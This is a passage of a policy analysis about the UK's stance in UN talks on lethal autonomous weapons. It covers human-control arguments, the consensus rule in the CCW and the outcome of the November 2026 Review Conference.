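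Austria made the same appeal to clarity in the GGE in 2021. It wanted binding rules on what is unacceptable and what states may do within agreed limits, to avoid "legal insecurity or ambiguities." The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that without such rules, some states might develop and use weapons that others consider illegal. This is the critics' best legal argument because it depends only on governments reading the law differently, which they plainly do, and would hold even if the law had no gap.

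Austria also joined Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand in a paper that separated the question of whether armed forces can use a weapon lawfully from the question "should we use this weapon?" The seven states thought ethics was a reason for limits in its own right. The UK's claim that there is no legal gap does not address this ethical argument. The UK's 2022 policy accepts that ethics matters, but leaves each government to apply its own principles.

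### A compendium instead of a treaty

The UK preferred guidance. In their November 2020 letter, campaigners had already told the government that a "compendium of good practice" should help states discuss new rules and not be "an end point". The following year Portugal proposed that states compile the existing humanitarian law relevant to autonomous weapons. Its model was the Montreux Document, a non-binding text on private military companies.

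Human Rights Watch reported that Portugal said a compendium would not rule out a treaty, but that several opponents of a treaty took up the idea as an alternative. Austria responded that academics and civil society had already done the work. The Philippines called the exercise a "distraction".

In 2022 the UK proposed an authoritative statement of how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, together with a collection of best practice. At the GGE in 2023 it offered its orders, directives and standard operating procedures as examples of what the collection might include.

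Guidance on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons could be useful because governments would have to record how they read the law. But it would be authoritative only where they agreed, which is a difficulty for the UK. If governments can agree on what the law requires of a commander who launches an autonomous weapon, they already have much of the content of a treaty, and if they can't, the claim that existing law is sufficient looks weaker. The UK can fairly reply that governments often accept in guidance what they would refuse in a treaty, and that guidance is easier to revise as the technology changes.

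The UK objected partly to the structure of the rules. In September 2021 Article 36 listed it with Russia, India and the United States among the states outside the emerging agreement to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Minor noted that a year later the UK endorsed a joint statement at the General Assembly that treated a combination of prohibitions and regulations as a way forward. By then the UK accepted the structure but still rejected new law.

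### Weapons that target people

Critics want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, even when users have good control over the weapons. Minor proposed banning systems triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which the UK has joined, uses the same words to define those mines.

The main argument concerns dignity. In their December 2021 letter, the UK campaigners said that reducing people to objects for machines to sense and kill crosses a "moral red line". Human Rights Watch drew on the scholar Peter Asaro, who argues that respect for dignity depends on who decides to kill and how, as well as on the result. In his view, the decision-maker must recognise the target as a human being, understand the value of life and reflect on whether the killing is justified. Critics also fear bias. Minor asked the UK whether it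 would accept weapons that select people by perceived race, gender or age, and pointed out that European law on data protection and AI already protects civilians from some automated decisions.

The dignity argument also applies to a munition that recognises an armoured vehicle, since it kills the crew without anyone having reflected on their lives individually, yet the proposed ban would permit it. The principle of distinction offers a better reason to treat weapons that target people differently from weapons that target vehicles, because a tank's shape is good evidence that it is a military target, while a person's shape is very little evidence of whether they are a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender. That reason is weaker where there are no civilians, so critics who want a ban without exceptions still need the dignity argument.

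The UK has hardly engaged with the ethics of autonomous weapons that target people. In 2022 the Bishop of Oxford asked whether a human would supervise every decision to take a life, and what assessment the government had made of the ethics of such weapons. UNA-UK reported that ministers did not promise this supervision or describe any assessment, and said only that they were aware of ethical concerns about misuse and breaches of the law. In its 2024 submission to the UN, the UK applied the same test of context-appropriate human involvement to all weapons with autonomous functions, and did not treat those that target people as a separate category.

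Ukraine's Saker Scout drone already uses computer vision to find and strike 47 categories of military equipment "as well as infantry", according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*.

### The UK's position in 2025 and 2026

The Labour government has kept both the phrase and the view that existing law is enough. At a 2025 Westminster roundtable described by UNA-UK, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged the UK to support a treaty. The panellists agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target lacks meaningful control. That October, Sarah Macrory, a legal counsellor at the UK mission in Geneva, told the General Assembly's First Committee that the GGE had made "significant progress", but she did not call for new law (Macrory (2025), in *Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*).

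The two sides now use almost the same vocabulary. The GGE's rolling text refers to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Human Rights Watch said in January 2026 that it cared more about the substance than the term. It wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack such control. It also asked states to restore a deleted passage that would have required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

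In March 2026 an MP asked whether the armed forces could legally require AI companies under contract to carry out fully autonomous lethal operations. In April, Pollard (2026) answered in *Armed Forces* that the Ministry "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities that operate without context-appropriate human involvement.

A month later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that the UK needed to be able to "take the human out of the loop when required" because its adversaries would not care about having one. He said this was consistent with current policy, and pointed out that some British missiles already find and strike targets themselves.

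He is probably right about the policy. Ministers had said in 2022 that people can exercise control by setting a weapon's parameters in advance. Unless control is understood that way, the Ministry's 2021 promise that no UK weapon could attack without human control is hard to reconcile with those missiles. Article 36 does not demand human approval for every strike either, but it does demand limits on area, duration and targets. The government has not specified which limits would apply once the human is out of the loop.

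Two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead that May, an accident that illustrated why such limits matter. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference, but Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering whether the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after jamming confused them.

The Review Conference that November left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

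## Whether the consensus rule blocks progress

Treaty supporters have outnumbered opponents in the CCW for years, but a single objection can stop them. They failed to win a negotiating mandate in December 2021, while Liddle was ambassador, and again in November 2026. Critics blame the consensus rule and the governments that use it, including the UK, which regards consensus as one of the CCW's strengths.

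### December 2021

The GGE finished its work for 2021 a few days before the Sixth Review Conference. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen, had written a draft report under which states would treat some autonomous weapons as unacceptable and regulate the rest to keep people in control of them. The draft proposed a new group for 2022 with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument". It also recommended a political declaration, according to Acheson (2021), in *Good faith and ambition need apply*, an editorial from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Pecsteen presumably included the declaration for governments that did not want a treaty.

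On 8 December, the last day, the group removed the two tracks and the negotiating mandate. In *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021), Stop Killer Robots blamed a small number of states, "including the US, UK, India and Russia", for using the consensus rule to block any progress towards regulation. The final report recommended no mandate and left the decision to the Review Conference, which extended the talks but did not ask the group to negotiate.

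Palestine had complained earlier in the session that many states call the CCW the only appropriate forum but also say it should not hold negotiations. Acheson does not record Palestine naming any state, but the description is close to the UK's position. A government can consistently think that a forum suits a subject and that a treaty is the wrong result. The complaint still has force, because if the UK persuades other governments to stay in the CCW, it keeps its veto over negotiations there.

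Liddle was more positive in his blog post of 11 January 2022, where he described the conference as one of two highlights of late 2021 and welcomed its mandate as a challenge to every camp to make proposals. He did not mention that the GGE's chair had proposed negotiations. The new mandate went further than the 2019 one, as he said, but not as far as Pecsteen's draft.

The UK proposed guidance on existing law in 2022 and joint draft articles in 2023, but neither proposal committed it to a treaty.

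### The UK's share of the blame

There is little public evidence of what the UK did on 8 December. UNA-UK's *Crucial UN meeting on killer robots as Reith Lectures highlight growing concern* repeated the accusation the following week, moved the UK to the front of the list and added that all four states were already developing autonomous weapons. But UNA-UK belongs to Stop Killer Robots and used almost the same words, so its account is hardly independent evidence. Neither group quotes the UK delegation or identifies a passage the delegation wanted to remove. Amnesty International and the Arms Control Association mainly blamed Russia and the United States.

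A minister had told the House of Lords a month earlier that the government was unconvinced by calls for a binding instrument, so the UK delegation is unlikely to have welcomed Pecsteen's mandate.

Blame is hard to divide under a consensus rule, because one objection blocks a proposal and further objections change nothing. If Russia was determined to refuse, the mandate would have failed whatever the UK did. A reluctant government can also avoid criticism by staying quiet when it expects another to object. The critics can fairly say that the UK was among the governments that did not want negotiations, but they have not shown that it changed the outcome.

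### The case for consensus

Stephen Doughty cited consensus as one of the CCW's merits when he defended it in 2025. The argument is that rules on autonomous weapons achieve little without the military powers building the weapons, and that those powers will follow only rules they have accepted. In its 2024 reply to the Lords, the UK had also warned that a treaty might restrain responsible countries while their adversaries ignored it.

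Japan made the argument more explicitly in views it sent to the UN in May 2024. It said that in a severe security environment, effective rules require consensus and the participation of all the states concerned, including those with advanced technology. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, found this reasonable, noting that a protocol without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan but not its neighbours. The UK could make a similar argument about Russia.

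A CCW protocol binds only the states that join it, even if every CCW member agreed to its adoption. The CCW has 128 parties, and 111 of them had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. A government that dislikes a future protocol on autonomous weapons could let others write it and then stay out. The consensus rule therefore protects a state from obligations it has not accepted, but also allows it to prevent others from using the CCW to accept obligations among themselves.

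Consensus may still produce a better treaty if it forces supporters to find terms that military powers will accept. That depends on whether those powers want any agreement. A government content with existing law loses nothing if the talks go on for years, so it has little reason to compromise.

### Routes around the rule

The UN General Assembly decides by majority. Its resolutions do not create a treaty by themselves, but the Assembly can set up negotiations or adopt a finished text for states to sign. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the UK and its partners took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days.

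The other highlight in Liddle's January 2022 post was a UK-sponsored resolution on threats in outer space, which the General Assembly had adopted on Christmas Eve although Russia and China voted against it. The resolution set up a working group, open to all UN members, to discuss responsible behaviour rather than negotiate a treaty. This was consistent with the UK's preference for norms over new law, but it also showed that the UK was willing to start a process over Russian objections when it wanted one.

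The UK has been more cooperative on autonomous weapons in the Assembly than its reputation in Geneva might suggest. It was one of the 70 states that made the October 2022 joint statement on prohibitions and regulations. In December 2023 it voted for the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which was led by Austria and passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the UK submitted its own in 2024.

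On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The UK did not vote against, but this does not show that it wanted a treaty, because "an instrument" can be non-binding.

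Willing governments can also get round the rule by writing a separate treaty. In 2021 UNA-UK recommended this if the Review Conference failed, citing the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. The UK joined both, although the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The UK also held the presidency of the Convention on Cluster Munitions while Liddle was ambassador, and he listed the presidency among his priorities for 2022.

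This precedent is awkward for the UK's claim that rules need to include the military powers. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied them to Ukrainian forces, so the treaty does not restrain every state that matters. Yet the UK thought it worth joining and leading. A better reason to treat autonomous weapons differently is that states would find it harder to check each other's compliance. A government can count its cluster munitions and destroy them, but whether a drone attacks without human approval may depend on a software setting that no outsider can see. The UK could therefore reasonably worry more about rivals who cheat, but the same difficulty would affect a treaty that every military power had joined.

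### Support for the rolling text

The GGE's next substantial step came in November 2023, when it received a new mandate to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group's Dutch chair began revising the rolling text the following year.

In September 2025 Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. The UK did not join them. According to Automated Decision Research, which monitors governments' positions, 76 states had said the same, alone or in groups, by 4 September 2026. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

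Counts of treaty supporters vary because they measure different things. The monitors' figure of 130 covers every state that has ever expressed general support for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters at the midpoint of the 2026 Review Conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Support was weaker among the 26 countries, including the UK, that spoke most at the GGE in March 2026. Of these, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Under the consensus rule, those eight can block an instrument even though they are a minority.

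The GGE adopted its elements that September. They recommend suitable limits on the types of target and on an operation's duration, area and scale, and a means of deactivating the weapon where feasible. They also call for safeguards against biased data and against people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Moyes had asked for limits of this kind years earlier, and Russia and the United States did not block them. This is the best evidence for the UK's view of consensus, since a treaty written without those two countries would not have put them on record in the same way.

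The group gave up stronger restrictions to reach agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out in a working paper that the group had failed to agree on specific prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles of humanitarian law, 日本時事新聞 reported. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had wide support but was left out of the final text. The group also did not agree to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

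### The November 2026 Review Conference

Governments came to the Seventh Review Conference with very different plans for the GGE. The United States wanted a non-binding document, arguing that states could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a compromise deadline of 2028.

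| Plan | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Mandate adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

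The consensus rule also applies to preliminaries such as the agenda, so a state can use up much of a five-day meeting without opposing a treaty. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. On the Monday, before the conference reached the mandate, Russia blocked the agenda. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working.

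A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a draft on Friday afternoon called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

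At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a draft to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". The draft no longer included a commitment to a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Opponents had also removed "negotiate" from Pecsteen's draft five years earlier. This time they removed it from a text that did not specify whether the instrument would be legally binding.

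Under the adopted mandate, the GGE is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should implement them. It will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its report to the 2028 meeting of CCW states must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so any member can block that recommendation too.

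This is still a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. It fits the pattern Liddle described in 2022, in which the talks advance from one stage to the next without settling the dispute over a treaty. Stop Killer Robots had set a stricter test, saying beforehand that states should reject a mandate with no specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". Any treaty supporter could have blocked the mandate under the consensus rule, but a veto is more useful to governments that can accept failure. No supporter used it, presumably because the likely alternative was no mandate at all.

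Løvold blamed Russia and the United States for the result and did not mention the UK. CNA also singled out the American and Russian opposition. The UK may have been willing to accept negotiations, or it may have had no need to object. Before the conference, Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that only about a dozen states opposed a binding instrument. She named the United States, Israel and Russia, according to Edwards (2026) in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

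Campaigners sharply criticised the deal afterwards. Van Rooijen said delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk" because armed forces are already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which also wants binding limits, called the deal "an empty agreement". Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, but saw the number that had supported one as a strong signal.

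Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere. The GGE meets again in March 2027, but treaty supporters can start their own negotiations before its 2028 report. If they do, the UK will have to decide, as it did over cluster munitions, whether to join a treaty that the United States is likely to stay out of.
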